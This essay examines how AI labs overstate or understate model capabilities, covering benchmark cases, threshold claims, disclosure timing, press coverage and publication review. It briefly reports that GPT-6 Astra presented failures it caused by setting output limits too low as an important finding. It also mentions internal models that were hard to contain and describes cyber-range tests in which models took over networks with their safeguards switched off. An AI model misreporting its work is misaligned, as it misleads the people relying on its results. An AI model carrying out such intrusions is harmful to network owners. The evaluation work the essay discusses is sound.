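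Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by the votes of visitors, who see answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. Developers could test models there in private and publish only the results they liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. The variants had code names such as kronus, gaia and uranus, but researchers could identify the developer because their answers described them as Llama, trained by Meta.

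Meta's variants were presumably not all equally good, and if each collected thousands of votes, luck would have mattered less than in the 50-question example. Choosing the best of several prototypes is also normal engineering. But rivals who submitted one model had only one chance at a lucky score, and people reading the ranking couldn't see that Meta had taken 27 chances.

The Llama 4 announcement had a second problem. Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard, but the model that earned it was an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the downloadable version was added to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the tuning in its launch material, so it had not said anything false, but the site's operators said it should have made it clearer that the high-scoring model was customised.

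Two versions of a model can share a name. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (a saved stage of the same model's training) later succeeded in 6 of 10. Someone quoting the success rate of "Mythos Preview" could mean either result. The improvement is also uncertain, because if the two checkpoints were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, a gap of at least three successes would still appear more than a third of the time.

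### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI put together with professional mathematicians. OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024. The company's research chief, Mark Chen, said that every model on the market scored below 2 percent on FrontierMath, and that o3 could score over 25 percent with a great deal of computing power.

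OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested the released model and got about 10 percent.

Sampling error can't account for the 15-point gap. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the standard error of the difference is a little under 4 points. Epoch suggested that the gap might come from better supporting software at OpenAI, more computing time, or differences between the two problem sets. The model itself also differed. OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released o3 for speed and everyday use, and the organisation behind another test, ARC-AGI, confirmed that the released model was not the o3 it had tested in December.

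OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure, close to the one Epoch later found, and Chen had mentioned the heavy computing. The announcement therefore contained most of what a careful reader needed, but people repeated the 25 percent figure, and many of them expected to get the model that had achieved it. A reviewer could have asked OpenAI to write that an unreleased version scored 25 percent with an unusually large computing budget and about 10 percent with less.

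OpenAI also did not mention that it had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch disclosed this arrangement only around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and solutions. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement, but readers would reasonably have wanted to know about the funding and access when they first saw the score.

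GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on a harder tier of the same benchmark, so the o3 figures are out of date. The same questions about version, budget and access to the answers apply to the new score.

### Compared with what

Readers can learn little from a score alone, because a test's designer decides how hard to make it. In November 2026, when launch posts were full of scores near 100 percent, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of professional work on which the best model scored 12 percent. People could therefore quote a recent score to make AI look either fully capable or weak. A comparison helps only if both sides worked under similar conditions.

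OpenAI handled one comparison for GPT-6 Astra rather well. On a test of operating a computer, it reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. Readers can see from the times that the new model's higher score didn't come from running longer. OpenAI also disclosed that the times came from simulations.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around interactive puzzles, but the comparison with older models may have been unfair. MindStudio, a software company with a blog about AI models, argues that Astra had an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models on the same chart took the test under less favourable conditions. Using such an adapter is defensible if customers get it too. But if MindStudio is right, the adapter accounts for part of the gap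 on the chart, and a reviewer should have asked for the older models to be rerun with it.

Even in a fair comparison, which model scores higher can depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on Epoch's index of many combined tests, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Calling Astra "the best model" was therefore accurate overall but not for programmers. Index scores also change, so a claim that cites one needs a date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 instead of 164, presumably because Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in.

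Many readers care most about how a model compares with a person doing a job. Hong and colleagues graded models by hand on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the checklist that Epoch would use for an employee's work. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for the highest score, each meeting 65 percent of the checklist items. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. A score of 65 percent doesn't mean a model could do 65 percent of the job unaided, because the items it missed may be the difficult ones. Fable 5.1, for example, had plenty of samples of Epoch's house style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read.

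In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's own index.

These results can also be quoted unfairly to understate what AI can do. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably in one try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A post saying that AI "failed every task at Epoch" would therefore be wrong about Epoch's work, although AI did fail every task left in the test.

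### Why a score can be too low

A test can miss an ability that a model has, in which case even a sincere report of the score understates what the model can do. Most advice about benchmark claims is instead meant to prevent exaggeration.

When a test score understates a model, the usual cause is weak elicitation, such as too little time or an unhelpful prompt. In the physics test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got no credit for one problem in the run with web search because it kept hitting the length limit set for its output. It solved the same problem in the run without web search.

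When Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Human testers have less excuse for this mistake, since they can look at a few of the failed runs before writing anything.

The computing budget behind a test score is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical detail. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate required models to succeed 80 percent of the time and use at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). An attacker can use more tokens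 than that. The estimate is a good example for other capability claims because it states the budget, so readers can tell that the figure would probably change with a bigger one.

Errors in the answer key also lower scores, most of all for the strongest models. If 10 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless model will score about 90 percent. Experts can then spend months discussing the missing 10 percent as if it were a weakness in the model.

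PHYBench greatly understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. After up to five attempts, 56 of the model's 100 answers still counted as wrong. An audit attributed 13 of these to errors in the benchmark, 40 to the marking program, and three to the model. The program had rejected correct answers, in some cases because they were written in an equivalent form. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that the model's average rose from 26.5 to 90.2 percent after the auditors removed the 13 faulty questions and marked the rest correctly.

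Chandra and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. They first thought GPT-6 Astra had got several more physics problems wrong, and asked the experts who had supplied the problems. In each case, the expert found a subtle error in their own solution, and Astra's answer was correct. If the team had trusted its answer key, it would have published a lower score and probably some explanation of the model's weaknesses.

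Researchers tend to recheck the answer key when a strong model disagrees with it, so they will rarely notice when the model and the key share a mistake. A careful team would also recheck a random sample of the answers it had marked as right.

Flawed tests seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart list Epoch's latest benchmark reviews, in which Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to decide on four. A lab employee who cites a benchmark has usually not checked its answer key, and a reviewer should at least find out whether somebody has.

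### Statements that a model is below a threshold

A score that is too low does the most harm when a lab uses it to say that a model isn't dangerous. Suppose a model can complete some harmful task in 5 percent of attempts. Testers who try ten times have a 60 percent chance of never seeing it succeed. Someone with bad intentions who tries the same model a hundred times has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

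If a model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence. For ten failures the exact limit is 26 percent, and for 300 it is about 1 percent. A lab that writes "the model was unable to do this" should therefore give the number of attempts and say whether the testers had removed the model's tendency to refuse. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but it provides no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

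A wrong answer key can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. For example, a model's laboratory protocol may get low marks because the marking scheme was written for a different but equally good method. A lab that wants to release the model has an incentive to check the marking only when the score looks alarming.

OpenAI worded its claim more carefully before it released GPT-6 Astra. It said its early results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the model reaching the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy, and it strengthened its safeguards accordingly. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

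The phrase "cannot rule out" rightly treats uncertainty as a reason for caution. A lab that says "we cannot show that the model is safe" has to either test harder or add safeguards. If it said "we have not shown that the model is dangerous" instead, it could leave its safeguards unchanged for as long as the evidence stayed weak, and weak testing produces weak evidence. The drawback is that readers learn little from "cannot rule out" about what the model can do. It could describe a model that had nearly passed every test or one that nobody had tested properly, so the lab still needs to publish the results behind it.

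### Late documents and unannounced models

Readers can't check any of these conditions if the lab hasn't published them. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, and published the model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. All three releases came before California law required such disclosures.

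In each case the company had its favourable scores ready on launch day. People who used the model during the gap knew how well it did at mathematics and programming, but had no account of its dangerous abilities. OpenAI's reason for skipping the GPT-4.1 card was partly sensible, since it already sold more capable models. But "not a frontier model" is a capability claim, like saying that a model is below a threshold, and readers would have looked for the evidence in the missing card.

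Labs have become more punctual in publishing cards for their biggest releases. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) dates OpenAI's card for that model to November 17, around the day the model launched.

System cards don't usually cover models that a lab has built but not announced. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Suppose an employee at such a lab tells an interviewer that "our models still can't do this reliably". This may be true if they mean only the public models, but most listeners will take it as a description of the state of the art, so the employee has underclaimed by leaving out what they know.

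Labs are selective about when they discuss internal models. OpenAI told the public about unreleased models when they had won Olympiad gold and when they had proved famous theorems. So outsiders hear about an internal model's best achievements, which may exaggerate its general ability, but much less about its scores on standard tests or its misbehavior. They can overestimate its ability in mathematics and underestimate its ability in hacking.

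Labs have respectable reasons for saying little about unreleased models. A model still in training changes from week to week, and its scores could help competitors. A lab could address both concerns by adding one sentence to its system cards, saying whether it has a substantially stronger model in use and whether the risk assessment covers that model. This would reveal no methods or scores, but it would stop readers from assuming that the public model is the lab's strongest.

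### A well-qualified claim

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published results that were alarming and easy to exaggerate. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.

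The AI Security Institute explains near the top of the post that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what happens when those safeguards are working, as they should be for the public. The abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), includes the same warning, so readers who stop after one paragraph of either document will still see it.

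The word "completed" is accurate too. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. With so few runs, even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate. A model with a true rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 runs about 5 percent of the time.

Thesis9 covers the other limits that the institute disclosed. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access for long. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems, which left fewer ways in but less to search through. The institute also made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started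 as attackers who already had a foothold. The institute plans to test models with and without that foothold in its next version, which will show how much the extra access helped.

The institute reports a median cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the median times, 15.4 and 42.6 hours. The five hours in that headline is a real result, but it comes from the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs. That run cost about $50, while a typical success took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

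The institute also said that its results could understate what the models can do. It described them as "a floor, not a ceiling", and noted that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

An accurate one-sentence version might be that, with its safeguards off and a foothold inside a hardened but unwatched network, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts at a median cost of $168. That is short enough for a social media post and still alarming. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the tests the first time and that he had expected the range to last much longer. His post, as Constantin quotes it, doesn't mention the safeguards or the setup error.

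## How inaccurate claims change the perception of risk

Someone who read only de Zoete's post might think that any paying user of GPT-6.2 Astra could now take over a company's network. A company might then buy protection against elaborate AI attacks while its staff still run software with years-old security holes. A rival lab might rush its next model. It may take little to prompt this, since OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes project after hearing rumours about Anthropic's models. If the predicted attacks don't come, readers will also take the next warning less seriously, even if it is correct.

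Underclaiming delays safeguards, because labs and governments pay for them when they believe a dangerous capability has arrived or is close. Underclaiming also makes progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose a model's success rate on a dangerous task rises from 10 to 30 to 50 to 70 percent over four releases, and the lab mentions the task only at the fourth. The public sees a jump from nothing to 70 percent and may conclude that nobody could have predicted it, although the lab's own staff saw the rate rise with each release.

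Exaggeration by a lab's marketing department and reticence from its lawyers don't average out. They usually concern different capabilities, since labs announce successes in mathematics more readily than progress in hacking. Even when both errors concern the same capability, they make the lab's statements less informative.

### What an announcement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a capability *C* is present after an announcement *A*:

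$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a lab's new model has some dangerous capability. The lab announces the capability 90 percent of the time when it is present and 10 percent of the time when it is absent. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability, and the lab announces it for 180 of them. The lab also falsely announces it for 80 of the other 800. So 180 of the 260 announcements are true, and a reader who sees one should be 69 percent confident that the model has the capability.

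If the lab makes false announcements 60 percent of the time, there are 480 of them alongside the same 180 true ones, so an announcement should raise the reader's confidence only to 27 percent. Until readers notice the change, their confidence will still rise to 69 percent and they will be too frightened, and after they notice, even a true warning will barely increase their concern.

A lab's silence also affects how likely a reader should think it is that a model has the capability. In the original example, the lab says nothing about 20 models that have the capability and 720 that don't, so a reader who hears nothing should lower their estimate from 20 percent to about 3 percent. But suppose the lab stays silent about 60 percent of the models that have the capability. It is then silent about 120 models that have it and the same 720 that don't, and the correct estimate is about 14 percent.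 A reader who still thinks the lab is candid underestimates the risk by a factor of about five.

| Announces when present | Announces when absent | Belief after an announcement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 40% | 15% | 40% | 15% |

In the last row, the lab misses 120 real capabilities and announces 120 that don't exist, so its 200 announcements match the true total. But most of those announcements are false, and the lack of an announcement gives little assurance that a capability is absent. A reader learns much less from this lab than from the one in the top row.

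These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any lab. Readers have to guess them from a few remembered cases, and they may well apply what they learned from one company to all the others. A careful lab can then lose credibility because of a competitor's false alarm.

### Bowman's argument against underclaiming

Bowman made the first extended case that underclaiming is a problem in its own right. Besides the neglect of newer models, he discusses a much-cited 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically added text to the passages in a reading test. People coped with the additions, but the best AI systems did not, and the strongest one they studied scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version. By 2019 a newer system scored 69, roughly halving the errors, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current" deep learning.

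In another example, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and other authors cited this as though it showed that language models perform badly. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" is the relationship between language and the world outside it. The argument then has no bearing on how well the system will translate or answer questions, since those tasks take place entirely in text.

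Bowman also objects to how people quote scores from adversarial tests, which researchers build from questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models will do badly too. Even a careful human would score zero on a test built from their own occasional slips and disagreements.

One objection is that hype does more harm than understatement. Bowman grants that hype is real and probably worst in industry publicity and the media, but he thinks that asking for good evidence in both directions would reduce both problems. He takes more seriously the temptation to play down a system's abilities so that fewer people deploy it harmfully. He expects this to backfire because a company that can see its software working will stop trusting researchers who say it doesn't, and will then ignore them when they correctly say that it discriminates against some of its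 users.

As a remedy, he proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say which kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it. He proposed no matching rule for successes, because developers tend to repeat those on each new generation of models anyway, whereas old failures go unchecked.

In 2021 any academic could have followed the rule by downloading the newer model and running the test again. Today the best model may be available only to its developer, so when a lab reports that a model failed a test, the report should include the same sentence about stronger internal models as the lab's system cards.

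Delay also does more harm than it used to. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At that rate, three-year-old findings, like many of those Bowman complained about, describe models about 23 times less capable on this measure than current ones. The institute's February estimate of 4.7 months would make the factor about 200, and newer models then beat that trend.

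### How exaggeration reaches the news

Most people hear about a capability claim from a journalist, so it matters whether journalists correct exaggerations or pass them on. The best evidence comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. Depending on the type of claim, 33 to 40 percent of the releases exaggerated. Some told readers to change their behaviour when the paper hadn't, some presented a correlation as a cause, and some applied animal results to people.

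When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when the release was accurate. For animal research the figures were 86 and 10 percent, and for advice they were 58 and 17 percent. Exaggerated releases didn't get significantly more coverage, so a press office that exaggerates may mislead the public without gaining much publicity.

This study was observational, and an exciting finding might independently tempt the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate. Some of the same researchers therefore ran an experiment, *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). They took 312 releases that nine British press offices were about to send out and randomly chose which would get suggested corrections. The suggestions matched the wording of causal claims to the evidence, for example by changing "increases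 cancer risk" to "may increase cancer risk" when the study had only found a correlation.

The effect was small, with news headlines matching the evidence in 56 percent of cases where the researchers had intended to correct the release and 52 percent where they hadn't. But many of the untouched releases were already accurate, and press offices rejected about 40 percent of the suggested changes to main claims. When Adams and colleagues instead compared releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence in 60 percent of cases where the release did and 32 percent where it didn't. That comparison was not randomised, so the true effect of careful wording probably lies between the two estimates. Coverage was the same in both randomised groups, where 55 percent of releases made the news.

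Press offices can also improve without anyone editing their drafts. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer such overstatements after the 2014 study appeared, though something else may have caused the drop.

Health reporters can usually check a press release against a published paper. Reporters covering an unreleased AI model may have only the lab's announcement, so they could be even more likely to repeat its exaggerations. Frontier labs also have less excuse for exaggerating, since the press will cover their big launches however cautiously the labs describe them.

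### Experiments on AI claims and public opinion

Researchers have run few experiments on how claims about AI change people's views, and most of the effects they found were modest. The largest described here, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), covered 10,800 people in Britain and the United States in 2024. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. In the two studies that used a five-point scale, reading them raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point.

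Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that such headlines distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, as critics often say they do. In one study, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms slightly lower, but a larger follow-up did not reproduce the result. The experiments measured only opinions, so they can't rule out that alarming claims divert research money to the wrong problems.

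The content of a claim seems to affect readers' views of AI more than its wording does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 people read neutral articles about AI, with or without wording that made the systems sound human. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and came away with a lower opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Those 97 had no separate comparison group, knew they were in a study about AI, and may have guessed its purpose. Still, a reviewer with limited time should probably check whether the model did what the draft says, and let "thinks" or "understands" pass.

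People also seem fairly insensitive to how soon a change is predicted. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that AI would cause large job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates generally caused no more concern than the later ones. Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment, but didn't change which policies they supported.

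Audiences that chose to attend an event have shown bigger shifts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median listener's estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Listeners who knew the least about the subject changed their estimates the most. There was no control group, and the audience was not typical, since its median estimate was already 50 percent before the event.

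Incidents may persuade people more than forecasts do. In focus groups for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the moderators unexpectedly needed a real example of harm before participants would find catastrophic risks plausible. If this holds more widely, a lab that omits a real incident may lower the public's sense of risk more than a lab that exaggerates a forecast raises it.

Even a large change in public fear may not change policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public already favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low among its concerns. Opinion of AI has since worsened. In a poll reported by Semafor, nearly four in ten American adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The poll can't show how much of that increase came from what the labs said.

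The idea that false alarms make people ignore later warnings follows from the arithmetic and fits common sense, but these experiments did not test it for AI. None of them showed people a lab's warning, told them it was false, and then measured their reaction to the next one.

### GPT-2 and the charge of marketing

Many sceptics think that labs call their models dangerous in order to advertise them. OpenAI first faced this charge in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. The company published only a small version, saying that people might misuse the full model.

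Policy specialists mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, but many machine-learning researchers did not. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) describes two complaints from academics, that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) points out that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, which suggests that the company wanted coverage. Withholding the model also made it harder to check the claim that it was dangerous. The researcher Delip Rao told The Verge (2019) that "too dangerous" had been "casually thrown out" without much thought or experimentation.

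OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In August it said it planned to publish the largest within a few months, unless its research partners found a problem or people misused the version already available. It published the largest version in November, so evidently neither had happened on a scale that worried it. By then other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the process mainly as a test case for future releases.

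Rao's criticism of the evidence has held up well. OpenAI had described a possible danger without measuring it, and by the time the full model came out, the company was presenting the release as a useful rehearsal. That doesn't show the warning was a publicity stunt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that policy specialists valued the attempt to set norms for publishing risky research "even if this particular work was not especially risky". OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by making that point in February.

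### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally because its capabilities had increased so much. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company instead gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

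Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* describes how Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing about a war to tell *New York Times* readers of a "stunning advance". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Mashable that Anthropic had left out the rate of false positives, the comparison with existing security tools, and the amount of human checking. She suspected that the company wanted investment and a reputation for safety. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, flyingpenguin complained that only seven of the system card's nearly 250 pages dealt with security.

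Anthropic did have a commercial interest, since it set a price for participants' use of the model. But a lab can profit from a true claim as easily as from a false one. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to assume a higher rate of false announcements, as in the second row of the table above, and then to look for independent measurements.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could do before April 2025. In the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. The institute warned that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.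 The model also failed a simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) split Anthropic's claim into two parts. One was that the model was much better at exploiting known flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models' similar scores had led some people to conclude that Anthropic was exaggerating, but several of those scores came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others came from tests that both models had nearly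 maxed out.

Anthropic's other claim, that the model was far better at finding flaws, is harder to judge. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But those organisations had begun searching much harder, with Anthropic paying for much of it, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security startup AISLE said small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a widely used and very heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

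Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", but Khlaaf was right that a comparison was missing. "Thousands of vulnerabilities" sounds like proof of a large improvement in finding flaws, but readers needed to know how many an older model would have found on the same budget. Anthropic supported one half of its claim much better than the other, and presented both with the same confidence.

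On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The release was consistent with the April warning, because Fable 5 came with safeguards that blocked hacking and Anthropic kept the less restricted version for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Sceptics could still take the release as an admission that the danger had been exaggerated.

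Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which had similar scores on many tests, and no catastrophe had followed. This is fairly weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because software companies spent those months fixing flaws in response to the warning, and if they fixed the right ones, attackers had fewer to use. A warning that people act on can therefore look like a false alarm afterwards, and readers who count it as one will trust the next warning less than they should.

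## What labs review before staff publish or post

Frontier labs publish few of their rules on what employees may say, and most of the evidence comes from former staff who have described the process on the record and from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. For example, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an employee with access to the tests could have asked how many flaws an older model would have found on the same budget, but outsiders don't know whether asking was anyone's job.

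### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google's process is the best documented. In December 2020, Reuters drew on Google's own webpages, internal correspondence and interviews with mostly anonymous staff to describe a new internal procedure for research on "sensitive topics". Google declined to comment. Insurance Journal carried the full report as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

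Google already checked its scientists' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. A new procedure, which employees said began in June 2020, also asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The procedure covered dozens of sensitive topics, including China, the oil industry, self-driving cars, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Because this consultation took place before a project had results, it couldn't check whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

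Google also intervened much later in the process. Shortly before a paper on recommendation systems was published, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had warned that such systems, which YouTube uses to choose videos, can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The authors replaced this warning with a statement that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed every reference to Google products. Both versions may be true, since a recommendation system can promote whatever its designers reward.

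The changes to two other papers did less damage. One team softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on translation, though it still mentioned having to fix inaccurate translations. Another team had shown that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After exchanging more than 100 emails with reviewers, that team kept the technical finding but removed a discussion of how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law. Machine-learning researchers may not be the best judges of the law, but Google also had an obvious interest in leaving that discussion out.

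Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, said Google had "a serious problem of censorship" if researchers could not publish appropriate work for reasons unrelated to good peer review. Her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had just left after a dispute over a paper on the possible harms of language models. Gebru said Google fired her for questioning an order not to publish it, but Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, a Google senior vice president, complained that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. An ordinary peer reviewer might also ask authors to cover omitted work, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Google was checking the paper's accuracy or protecting its products.

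### Tougher rules at Google DeepMind

Google later merged its Brain research group into DeepMind. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had joined Brain in 2018, left in March 2025 and gave some of his reasons in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leaders, who in his view did not share his beliefs that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientists should write papers without "the puff of a PR release" or the hedging of a legal brief.

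When reviewers add promotional language and legal hedging to a paper, it can overstate a product's benefits and understate its faults relative to the evidence. Carlini gives no examples because he didn't think the details of his internal complaints were of public interest, so readers can't tell how often either problem occurred. He was also leaving for a competitor, although he praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

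About four weeks later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals before publishing and that certain papers faced a six-month embargo.

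Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the anonymous sources also said DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Delaying a paper about OpenAI's flaws may be reasonable, since security researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. Holding back a poor result for Gemini is harder to defend. Suppose DeepMind's researchers compare Gemini with a rival on 20 tasks, write a paper about each, and find that Gemini wins ten and loses ten. If the company blocks half of the papers in which Gemini loses, the public sees ten wins and five losses and concludes that Gemini wins two-thirds of the time. Checking the published papers one by one would not reveal the problem, because each is accurate.

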